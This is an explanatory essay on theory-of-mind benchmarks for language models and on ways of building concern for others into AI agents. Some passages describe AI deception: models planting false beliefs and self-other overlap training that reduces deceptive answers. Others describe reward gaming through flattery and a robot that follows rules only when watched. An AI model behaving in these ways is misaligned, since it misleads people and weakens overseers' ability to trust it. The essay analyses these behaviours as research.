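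We should read several of these results differently depending on whether the aim is a reliable assistant or a model of the human mind. The program that You and colleagues used could answer fifth-order questions perfectly from a correct list, though the people in their pilot got nearly all such questions wrong. Perfect scores on these questions are excellent for an assistant, but they would count against a model of the human mind. The word "thinks" also shifts a model's answers, which is a fault in an assistant. But people show a weaker version of the same shift, so it may be a clue that people and models have learned something similar about the word.

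To learn how a model computes its answers, researchers need evidence beyond test scores, such as consistency tests, patterns of errors or the kind of experiment that revealed lookbacks. No one knows whether people also keep a separate record for each character in this way. For someone deciding whether to let a model handle a hospital's messages, that question matters much less than whether the model's record is right.

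### What a pass and a failure license one to conclude

How much a pass should change our minds depends on how likely it would have been without any grasp of beliefs. We can write this as a ratio:

P(pass | the model tracks beliefs) / P(pass | the model uses a shortcut).

A model can always pass the standard Sally-Anne question by naming the first hiding place, so the ratio is close to 1 and a pass is almost no evidence that the model tracks beliefs. The ratio is much higher for Kosinski's eight matched stories, because that shortcut fails the true-belief stories. Even then, a pass only counts against the shortcuts that the test's designers anticipated. It is reasonable to conclude that a model that passes tracks beliefs in stories of that kind, but whether it does so in long conversations or unusual situations is less certain until somebody tests them.

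A failure shows that the model is unreliable on that kind of question under those conditions. Concluding that it lacks the underlying ability also requires ruling out a wrong answer key, misleading wording and too little chance to reason. The four models that averaged 20 per cent on fourth-order questions when answering directly got three times as many right with reasoning on, so the first score understated their ability. The case for a missing ability is strong if a model still fails with clearer wording and time to reason, on questions that most people answer correctly.

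A model's failure on a belief attribution test matters to a hospital even if a better prompt would have produced the correct answer. If an assistant wrongly assumes that the night nurse heard the evening handover and so doesn't tell her about a patient's insulin, the patient is in the same danger either way. A pass is also less reassuring than it might seem, because a model that can say what the nurse believes when asked may still not use that information when it decides whether to message her.

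## From reporting what others believe to acting on it

If someone asks a hospital's AI assistant whether the night nurse has heard about the insulin, it may correctly answer that she hasn't. This is literal theory of mind, correctly reporting or predicting another agent's mental state or behaviour when asked. Functional theory of mind means choosing actions that suit what another agent knows, believes or intends, without being asked about it, as when the assistant messages the nurse because she hasn't heard.

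Matthew Riemer and colleagues drew this distinction in a 2025 position paper, *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*. They argue that question-based tests don't measure whether a model adapts to its partner. Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors against a man who always plays rock. If it correctly predicts his next move when asked, it gets full marks on such a test, even though it might then play scissors and lose. The conversations in FANToM have the same limitation, because nobody in them reacts to the model. A question also signals to the model that somebody's belief is relevant.

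### One story, three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use what they can report. They collected 1,147 two-sentence stories, written by language models and approved by three human annotators each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions with two options each:

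1. **Mental state.** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. **Behaviour.** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. **Judgement.** Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see inside a closed can. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models.

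| | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Guessing would score about 50, so GPT-4o's score of 15.3 reflects a consistent error. The model seems to judge Mary by what the reader knows. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour would keep away "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, though nothing in the story would make the neighbour suspect one.

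The scores for mental states are less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answers "no" gets 100 per cent. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, scored 91.8 on this question, while the three-billion version scored 62.1. The smaller one probably just answers "no" more often. Adding matched stories in which Mary has seen the mould would reveal this bias. The low scores on the other two questions would still be failures, since the right answer there is also always of the same kind and most models missed it.

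"Reasonable" is slightly ambiguous, since a model could take it to mean that buying mouldy crisps turned out well. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, so the wording can't be very misleading.

The researchers also tried putting the model's own answer about Mary's awareness into the prompt for the later questions. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 on judgement. GPT-4o improved too, but reached only 42.2 on judgement. The researchers also tried telling three models to think step by step. On judgement, this helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet far less than the reminder did, and it reached only 39.4. GPT-4o scored 39.2, nearly as high as with the reminder, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.2, compared with 25.8 with the reminder.

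### Whether models lack the reasoning or fail to use it

The gap has two obvious explanations. A model may be unable to reason from what Mary believes to what she will do, or it may be able to but not do so unprompted. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) compared how much of the gap several kinds of help would close in three open-weight models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters.

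The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 8B, which got 99.4 per cent of the mental-state questions right but only 28.9 per cent of those about behaviour. A reminder of what the character knew raised the second figure to 63.2. Adding a short burst of training on a solved question from a similar story, just before each test question, brought it to 69.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reminder, which changed nothing inside the model. (The exact figures depend on how one tests. Gu and colleagues had measured the same model at 88.1 and 38.5.)

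This favours the view that the model can do the reasoning but doesn't do it unprompted. However, the reminder also reveals that Mary's ignorance matters, which a model with functional theory of mind would recognise without help.

Other results are harder to explain this way. When Saxena and colleagues put the solved question into the prompt instead of training on it, Llama's score for behaviour rose to 66.0, but its score for judgement fell from 26.2 to 14.0. If the example had taught Llama to take the character's point of view, both scores should have risen. Llama may have picked up a hint about which sort of answer to choose.

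The researchers also used DynToM, a set of stories in which people's mental states change from one scene to the next. Even when the prompt included a table of the correct mental states, the three models answered only 42.2, 22.0 and 14.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Each question had seven or eight options, so the lowest score is about what guessing would produce. Here the models do seem to lack some of the reasoning, although a better prompt might have helped. Nobody has yet repeated this comparison with the largest models.

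All of these questions are still literal in Riemer's sense, because even the one about whether Mary will pay asks the model for a prediction. A test of functional theory of mind must require the model to act.

### A household task in EnactToM

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, built 300 tasks in which two or more language-model agents work together in a simulated home. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In one task, three agents have to put a picture frame on a particular cabinet:

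- Agent A knows which cabinet it is, but can't enter the kitchen, where the cabinet stands.
- Agent B knows that the frame is in the closet, but can't enter the closet.
- Agent C can enter both rooms, but knows neither fact.

A and B should each tell C what they know. In the example run, A spent its first turns looking for objects and sent no message. B didn't know which cabinet was right, so it picked one and told C to use it. C put the frame there, and B announced that all the goals were complete. A didn't name the right cabinet until turn 16, when the run was nearly over. It had known the answer from the start but apparently hadn't considered that B would have to guess.

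The researchers write each goal partly in terms of who knows what. Let φ be the fact that a bowl is on a table. Then K_B(φ) means that B knows the bowl is on the table, and

K_A(K_B(φ))

means that A knows that B knows it. In this system, an agent knows a fact once it has observed it or received a message about it. B might put the bowl on the table, which makes K_B(φ) true, and then tell A. A goal with two nested operators has a depth of 2, and the tasks go up to a depth of 3. The operators cover knowledge but not false belief, so EnactToM tests whether agents handle each other's ignorance, not each other's mistakes.

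A failure could also come from clumsy navigation or a missing object. To rule this out, the researchers first ran each task with everybody's secrets revealed to every agent, and discarded it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. The check is good, but it doesn't isolate theory of mind perfectly, because sharing the secrets also saves the agents the work of sending messages. To compensate, the researchers doubled the number of turns and messages in the real test.

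The functional score depends only on the physical part of the goal, such as whether the bowl ends up on the table. The "knows that" part is the basis for the literal test, in which the agents answer questions after each run, such as what another agent would report about a cabinet.

### What the EnactToM scores show

The benchmark has a standard set of tasks and a hard set, and each model attempted every task three times. The table gives average success per attempt, in per cent.

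| | Standard: completes task | Standard: answers belief questions | Hard: completes task | Hard: answers belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

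On the hard tasks, the models answered the belief questions correctly 45 per cent of the time on average but succeeded in only about 5 per cent of their attempts. Juneja and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, the share of tasks that a model completes on all three attempts, and all seven models scored zero on it.

That zero adds little to the averages, which already show that the models did very badly. If its attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 6.7 per cent of the time would complete all three attempts at a task only about once in 3,000 tasks. Judging by its figures, Gemini-Pro probably had eight successes on the hard set, each on a different task.

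The researchers also selected tasks on which models would do badly. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and 90 per cent of the examples for the hard set were tasks that GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. A further filter kept a task only if the model used for checking failed it when information was private and passed it when information was shared. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the scores are weak evidence of how often models would fail at ordinary household cooperation.

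The sample also seems smaller than the 150 tasks per set that the researchers state. The overall shares of tasks completed on all three attempts, or on at least one, are all multiples of 2.5 per cent. This pattern and the margins of error both fit a sample of 40 tasks. With only 40 tasks, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

Results on the standard set complicate the claim that models can say what others know but can't act on it. Both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 also did slightly better at acting, but they and GPT-5.4-mini had incomplete runs, and missing attempts counted as failures. Every model also did better on the belief questions in the hard set than in the standard set. Since the models were the same, the hard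 set's questions must have been easier, which would explain part of the gap between answering questions and completing tasks there. Perhaps teammates learn less when a task stalls, so it is easier to say what they know.

The researchers read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent withheld a vital fact until a partner had acted on a wrong guess, as A did with the cabinet. Some of the other attributions are more doubtful. In one case, an agent opened a fridge and never told its teammates. Since only physical goals count towards success, its silence alone couldn't have caused the failure.

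In another, the team had to leave the fridge open, but one agent had a private goal of leaving it closed. It told the others that it would close the fridge and then did so. The researchers count this as a failure to foresee how teammates would respond. But the agent could equally have understood the team's goal and given more weight to its own. In that case, the fault lies in its objective, and with a better model of its teammates it might only have learned not to announce its plan.

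### Causing a belief without talking

Acting is usually harder than answering questions, whether or not other minds are involved. A planner has to get every step right, whereas someone answering a question can consider it in isolation. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues dealt with this in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026) by testing the same situations through both actions and questions.

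They gave the model a state of affairs to bring about. For example, Olivia should believe that the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The model can move people and objects between rooms but can't tell anyone anything. A solution takes three steps:

1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
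3. Move the laptop to reception while she is away.

This is the Sally-Anne story with the model playing Anne. Some goals are more complicated, such as making one person believe something false about what another believes, and some combine two or three such goals. In the question version, the model reads a story in which the goal has already come about, and it passes only if it correctly answers a question about each part of the goal. The percentages below are for the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

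| | Brings about the goal | Answers every question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Human participants | 54.8 | not tested |

Three of the models show the expected gap, but GPT-5 doesn't. Its answers also hardly predicted its actions. It acted successfully in 82 per cent of the situations where it had answered correctly, and in 73 per cent of those where it had not. If GPT-5 acted by first working out what each person believed, as it does when answering questions, we would expect a much closer link. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at problems posed as agent tasks.

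GPT-5's lead over people calls for some caution. The human participants did the task by dragging pictures on a screen, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-based pilot. They had one attempt at each task and little reason to care how they did. However, the researchers had already excluded anyone who couldn't pass two simple practice tasks, which probably raised the human scores.

The researchers also found that GPT-5's success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did. They suggest that models may rely more on the associations of particular words than people do. On the false-belief tasks, though, GPT-5's pass rate varied by about 4 percentage points, which chance alone could produce with 88 tasks per setting.

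All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but it offers limited reassurance. Producing false beliefs takes more planning, because the model has to keep people from seeing something, so the difference reflects the models' ability rather than their willingness. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5.

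### Coordinating without a message

In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (July 2026), Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues tested coordination with a word game. Two copies of the same model play, one as a tailor and the other as a surgeon. Each sees the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" in random order. They can't communicate, and they win only if they choose the same word. Each has to find a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players and that each expects the other to choose.

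The best choice depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | It fits both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, so the tailor has to give way |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | It depends on neither job |

Both players learn from the prompt which situation they are in. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations, but it struggled in the third unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. In the second situation, most of the other 13 models matched on the expected word in only about 20 to 30 per cent of games, compared with about 6 per cent for random choice. In the third, most players chose the word that suited their own job.

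When both players know both jobs, a model can win by word association. "Stitches" goes with both "tailor" and "surgeon", and a player can notice this without considering what either player knows. Rocca and colleagues found this reasoning in some of the successful games, more often among the weaker models. It doesn't carry over to the other two situations. They also found many games in which both players correctly described what the other knew but still chose different words.

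Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word sets, of which there were only ten, and this gave it an advantage when it played because its own associations decided which words went with which job. It also graded the models' reasoning. Two copies of the same model can also agree more easily. If both happened to choose the first word in alphabetical order, they would win every game, and in the tailor's game they would even choose "bicycle". People might not choose "bicycle" when neither player knows the other's job, because "stitches" also stands out as the word that links two of the others. The researchers plan to test this with human players.

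### Hide-and-seek against a program

When a model's opponent is a program rather than a person, researchers can look inside the opponent to check whether the model has read it correctly. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026), models played 50 rounds of a simple hide-and-seek game. Each player chooses one of two places. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's points are the reverse. Some opponents keep an explicit probability for the model's next move and update it after every round, so the researchers know exactly what those opponents believe.

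One opponent has no beliefs. It repeats its last choice if it won and switches if it lost. A model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning beat this opponent by 38 points per match as the seeker, winning about 44 of 50 rounds. The same model beat an opponent that reasons about how the other player learns by only 1 point, and it lost to GPT-5.4 by about 9. It had evidently learned to exploit the first opponent's habit, which helped little against opponents without that habit.

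Better play didn't bring better knowledge of the opponent's beliefs either. After training on good moves, Qwen2.5-7B improved in both roles against the opponent that reasons about learning. But when asked, partway through recorded games, how likely the opponent thought each choice was, it was typically off by about 13 percentage points. Always answering "50 per cent" would have been off by about 10. This check covered only six matches.

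GPT-5.4 also had trouble inferring its opponent's belief. When it had to report that belief from the record of play, it also did worse than a constant answer of 50 per cent. But when Xie and colleagues told it the opponent's true belief, it picked the best action in 96 per cent of decisions, up from 67 per cent. SimpleToM shows a different weakness, because its models could usually say what Mary knew but then didn't use it.

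### Whether success requires a model of the other mind

Jared Moore and colleagues designed MindGames, published in 2025, to test planning theory of mind, the ability to plan how to change what another person thinks. A model tries to persuade someone over several steps by presenting facts in a chat. But persuasion may not require understanding the listener. A salesman who recites the same three facts to every customer may persuade most of them if the facts are good. We can't tell from his sales figures whether he has noticed that one customer is worried about the price and another already owns the product. To find out, we would have to change what a customer believes or wants and see if he changes his pitch.

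GPT-5 could likewise have brought about many of Slater's simpler goals by letting a character see an object, sending her away, and then moving the object. This recipe works because every character goes wherever GPT-5 sends them and believes exactly what they last saw. It still depends on a fact about minds, that people go on believing what they last saw until something corrects them. The recipe is therefore a model of people in general, close to minimal mindreading, and both would fail if a colleague phoned Olivia to say the laptop had been moved.

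A player can beat an opponent that repeats its winning choices without knowing anything about the opponent's mind. It needs only the opponent's last choice and whether that choice won. We can't tell from payoffs alone whether a player is doing this or following its opponent's changing beliefs, at least until the opponent changes strategy.

The functional test of awareness is the best way to separate these cases, and Rocca's word game comes closest to it. The game keeps the jobs and words the same and varies only what the players know about each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved from "stitches" to "scalpel" when the surgeon no longer knew who the tailor was, which is good evidence of functional theory of mind in this small setting. It may have followed a short rule, such as choosing the other player's word whenever that player doesn't know your job, but such a rule still takes the other player's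 knowledge into account.

The word game is easier in one respect, however, because its prompt states who knows what. In the night nurse case, an assistant has to work out for itself that she missed the move, see that this matters and decide to message her. A model that does well at one of these steps may fail at another. EnactToM requires something like the whole sequence, and the best models completed fewer than half of even the standard tasks.

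The results with reminders and supplied beliefs suggest a practical remedy. An ordinary program could record what each nurse has seen or read, like the lists that You and colleagues had models write for nested beliefs, and show the model the relevant entry before it acts. This should help in the insulin case, where a log of who was on the ward is enough to establish what the nurse knows. It would help much less with a colleague who opens the wrong drawer, because no log records her beliefs and the model would have to infer them from her actions.

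## How concern for others can enter an agent's objective

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant knows that the night nurse missed the handover. If its objective rewards only clearing its own task queue, messaging her is just extra work. It has a reason to tell her only if its objective also gives weight to her situation, and someone has to decide how much.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists study how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's, for example by having them choose between ways of dividing money. They call this weighting a person's social value orientation, and they can express it as an angle φ:

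U = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) used this scale for self-driving cars in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* and named four of the angles.

| Angle | Name | Weight on own payoff | Weight on the other's | What the agent tries to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruistic | 0 | 1 | The other's payoff |
| 45° | Prosocial | 0.71 | 0.71 | The total |
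| 0° | Egoistic | 1 | 0 | Its own payoff |
| −45° | Competitive | 0.71 | −0.71 | Its lead over the other |

Dividing the formula by cos φ gives the swindler's formula, with w equal to tan φ. He stopped selling to the pensioner when w rose above 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 11°. Most people's angles are well above that or close to zero. In the studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people were classed as prosocial and about 40 per cent as egoistic.

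### A robot and a person at a doorway

Suppose a robot and a woman carrying a full tray reach a doorway at the same moment. The robot gains 10 by going first, which costs her 8 because she has to step back. If it waits, it gains 6 and she loses nothing. The two options are worth

U(go first) = 10 cos φ − 8 sin φ and U(wait) = 6 cos φ.

When φ is 0°, going first scores 10 and waiting scores 6, so the robot goes first. At 45°, going first scores about 1.4 and waiting about 4.2, so it waits. The robot switches at about 26.6°, where the two scores are equal (4 cos φ = 8 sin φ, so tan φ = 0.5).

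Suppose the robot is at 45° but wrongly believes that stepping back would not reduce her payoff. It then values going first at 7.1 and waiting at 4.2, so it goes first.

| | Knows that going first costs her 8 | Believes that it costs her nothing |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0° | Goes first | Goes first |
| φ = 45° | Waits | Goes first |

The robot waits only if it has both concern for her and an accurate model of her. At 0° it has no concern for her, so better sensors won't make it wait. Nor will a larger angle if its model wrongly predicts that stepping back doesn't inconvenience her.

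The angle also means little until the designers decide how to measure the two payoffs. The robot's 10 might stand for seconds saved and the woman's 8 for spilled soup, and there is no objective way to convert one into the other. If the designers had scored her inconvenience as 4, the robot would switch to waiting at 45° instead of 26.6°. A prosocial robot can also still cause harm. If waiting were worth only 1 to the robot, it would go first even at 45°, because its gain of 9 would exceed her loss of 8.

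### Estimating how much drivers care

Schwarting and colleagues wanted self-driving cars to predict whether a human driver would make room for them. For each possible angle, which represents how the driver weighs others' interests against his own, their software works out the path he would take and compares it with his actual path. The closest match gives the most likely angle. This is another use of inverse planning, here to infer concern for others.

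They tested it on recordings of 92 cars merging onto a congested American highway. In the baseline, each car treated the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes, much as Trautman's independent planner treated pedestrians. Setting the baseline's prediction error at 1, they found:

| How the software modelled drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| As obstacles | 1.000 |
| As reacting to each other, all egoistic | 0.947 |
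| As reacting, with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
| As reacting, with an angle updated throughout | 0.753 |

Schwarting and colleagues emphasise the 25 per cent improvement over the baseline, but part of that comes from letting drivers react at all. Adding the angle accounts for the fall from 0.947 to 0.753, about 20 per cent, which is still a large gain for a single extra number.

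It is less clear that the angle measures concern. In one merge, the software estimated that a driver was egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five, when he dropped back to let another car in, and egoistic again once he had closed the gap. People's feelings about strangers probably don't change that fast, and he may have dropped back to avoid damaging his own car. Merging drivers also came out as more competitive than drivers already in the lane, but drivers whose lane is ending have to push in somewhere. The angle describes a driver's current behavior, which is what is needed for prediction, but his motives may be quite different.

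A car can estimate other people's concern for others without having any of its own. An egoistic car could use the same estimates to find the drivers most likely to give way and cut in front of them. Designers have to set the car's own angle separately, and Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the car might become more competitive while merging. Engineers are still working on such designs, as in *Drive with SVO* (2026).

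### Rewarding other people's welfare

The most direct way to produce concern for others in an agent is to add a term for their welfare to its reward. A narrow version penalises particular harms, such as hitting someone, and works for harms the designers anticipated. A broader version requires measuring how people are doing, which no instrument can do directly.

Any substitute can fail to track what it stands for. A robot that earns points when patients smile might tell jokes to a man who needs a doctor. If patients rate the robot, it may learn to flatter them or to ask for ratings only after good news. These failures resemble the false belief at the doorway, but better information wouldn't necessarily prevent them. The robot may correctly infer that the patient needs a doctor and still be rewarded only for his smile.

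Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed in 2022 to reward an agent for giving others more choice, so that it doesn't need to know what they want. The agent estimates how many different situations another agent could reach in the near future and tries to increase that number, for instance by opening a door. The team tested this in three simulated environments where one agent's success depended on another's help. The helpers did about as well as agents trained directly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

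Designers can reward an agent for giving other people more options, since most goals are easier to achieve with more options. But counting options ignores which of them matter. Suppose a robot can hold open one of two doors for a nurse, one to a store room with twelve places to stand and the other to a small pharmacy with three. If it counts the places she can reach, it will open the store room even when she needs insulin from the pharmacy. More options also don't always make a person better off, as when an open stair gate lets a toddler reach more places. In a busy ward, giving one person more choice can leave someone else with less, so the designers still need a way to weigh people against each other.

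### Self-other overlap

Another approach leaves the reward alone and changes how a model represents other people. In 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio, a software company, described self-other overlap training. They gave a language model pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about the model itself and one about somebody else. They then adjusted the model to shrink the difference between its internal activations for the two, roughly

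loss = average of (activation for self − activation for other)².

A model that represents others much as it represents itself may be less likely to deceive them, since it has no reason to deceive itself. Neuroscientists have found a similar overlap in people, whose brains respond in partly the same way when they feel pain and when they see someone else in pain.

In the main test, a would-be burglar asks the model which of two rooms to enter, and the model can deceive him by naming the one with the cheap object. Mistral-7B did this in 73.6 per cent of cases before training and 17.2 per cent afterwards. In two larger models, deceptive answers fell from 100 per cent to 9.3 per cent in one and 2.7 per cent in the other.

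Those are large effects from a simple method, but they concern honesty rather than concern for others. Here, the honest answer tells a burglar where the valuables are, which harms the owner. A model might also stop deceiving because it has become worse at distinguishing its own knowledge from other people's. To deceive Bob, it has to represent him as believing something it knows to be false, and the Sally-Anne task requires the same ability. If training weakened this ability, the model would be more honest but would also assume that the night nurse knows whatever it knows. Anyone using the method should therefore run false-belief tests before and after training.

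Self-other overlap can also only extend to others the concern that a model already has for itself. A person who treats her neighbour as herself will feed him when he is hungry, because she feeds herself. But it isn't obvious that a language model wants anything for itself, and a machine that does have needs may wrongly assume that people share them. For example, a delivery robot that took a tired nurse to be like itself would lead her to a charging point.

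### Imitation and human-like social drives

Most people care about others to some extent, so a machine that copies people should copy some of the behaviour that comes from caring. Language models copy people when they learn to predict human text, and later training on people's ratings tends to favour considerate answers.

A model that learns to imitate people from their writing also learns to imitate swindlers, because some of that writing is by or about them. The prompt can affect which character the model imitates. People have also left few examples of how to behave in some situations a machine might face, such as being able to deceive everyone without risk of discovery.

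Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, describes a dispute about how far imitation can be trusted. Optimists point out that language models mostly behave decently. Pessimists reply that this decency is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he expects the most capable future systems to learn mainly from reward rather than imitation. He asks what that reward would have to include.

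Byrnes's answer draws on what he thinks the human brain rewards. Sympathy Reward, as he calls it, makes it pleasant when others feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. You feel good if the other person seems pleased with what you are doing and bad if they seem annoyed. The effect spreads to situations where that person is absent and you only imagine what they would think. Byrnes believes this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

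An engineer can't get the same effect just by rewarding good behaviour. If she presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following them, which leaves it free to break them when she is out of the room. In his account, human reward depends on a person's thoughts as well as on what happens. People can feel ashamed of a plan they have only considered, for example. To make a robot's reward work this way, a designer would need to recognise from its internal activity when it is thinking about people and how they feel. Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this yet. The brain mechanism he proposes is also still a hypothesis.

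Copying these drives exactly could be a mistake in any case. Byrnes worries that an extremely capable machine with only sympathy might keep everyone permanently drugged and blissful, and that one with a drive for approval might flatter or brainwash people to get it. He hopes that the two drives would restrain each other, as they seem to in most people, and that the machine could come to take pride in honesty. But people developed these drives among others of roughly equal power who could catch them out, and a machine that could outwit everyone around it would not face that check.

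Another question is whose welfare the agent should care about. People sympathize with some animals and occasionally with teddy bears, but sometimes fail to sympathize with other people. A machine that made similar mistakes might waste effort comforting toys or treat some patients as objects.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expressed a similar hope in August 2025 when he called for AI with "maternal instincts". A mother is his example of a more capable being who lets a less capable one influence her. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an AI.

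### What language models do in economic games

Economists measure generosity with simple games for points or money, and several teams have now given these games to language models. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that answer directly with reasoning models from the same companies. Three of their games test cooperation:

- **Dictator Game.** The model has 100 points and a partner has none. It decides how many to give.
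- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Both players have 100 points. Each can keep them or give them to the other, who receives double.
- **Public Goods Game.** Four players have 100 points each and can keep them or put them into a pot, which the game doubles and splits equally.

Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model. The figures below are the average percentage of points given in the first game and, for the other two games, the percentage of runs in which the model gave its points away.

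| | Dictator Game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 |

"Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models" takes its title from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time, though psychologists still argue about what that showed. Language models generally follow the same pattern. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing in the Public Goods Game, the share of runs in which it contributed fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent.

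They suggest that human feedback teaches models to give, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This is speculative, and a simpler possibility is that a model that reasons about a Prisoner's Dilemma identifies the game and gives the textbook answer, which is to keep the points. Neither explanation accounts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept giving when it reasoned, or DeepSeek-V3, which hardly gave in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without reasoning.

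We can use the angle φ to check whether these choices fit a stable concern for others. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, giving costs 100 and benefits the partner by 200, so it is worthwhile only above 26.6°, the same threshold as in the doorway example. In the Dictator Game, each point given costs one and benefits the partner by one. An agent that followed the formula would keep everything if its angle were below 45° and give everything away if it were above. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 per cent of runs, which fits the formula only at exactly 45°, where every split is equally good. DeepSeek-R1's choices are even harder to reconcile with the formula, because it gave 28 per cent when a point was worth one to its partner but nothing when it was worth two.

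No single weight on the partner's points fits all the choices. A more flexible concern could explain some of them, since points may matter more to a partner who has none, as in the Dictator Game, than to one who already has 100.

Reasoning models have changed since then, and reasoning evidently doesn't always make them selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. These included a generous partner and an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating and otherwise takes advantage of it. The newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with the generous partner and 17.7 per cent with the extortionate one.

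Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models played similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that trained a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell over time from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

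### Why a generous choice may not show concern

A model could give points away because doing so earns it more later. The last round of a game is the best test of this, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Affonso told the models they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, which looks strategic. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people.

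Affonso interprets this as Claude valuing cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that Claude may not have thought through what the last round implies. Gemini's zero doesn't prove indifference either. Cooperating with a cooperative partner in that game lowers an agent's score by 2 points and raises the partner's by 3, so an agent with w = 0.5 would still defect in the last round.

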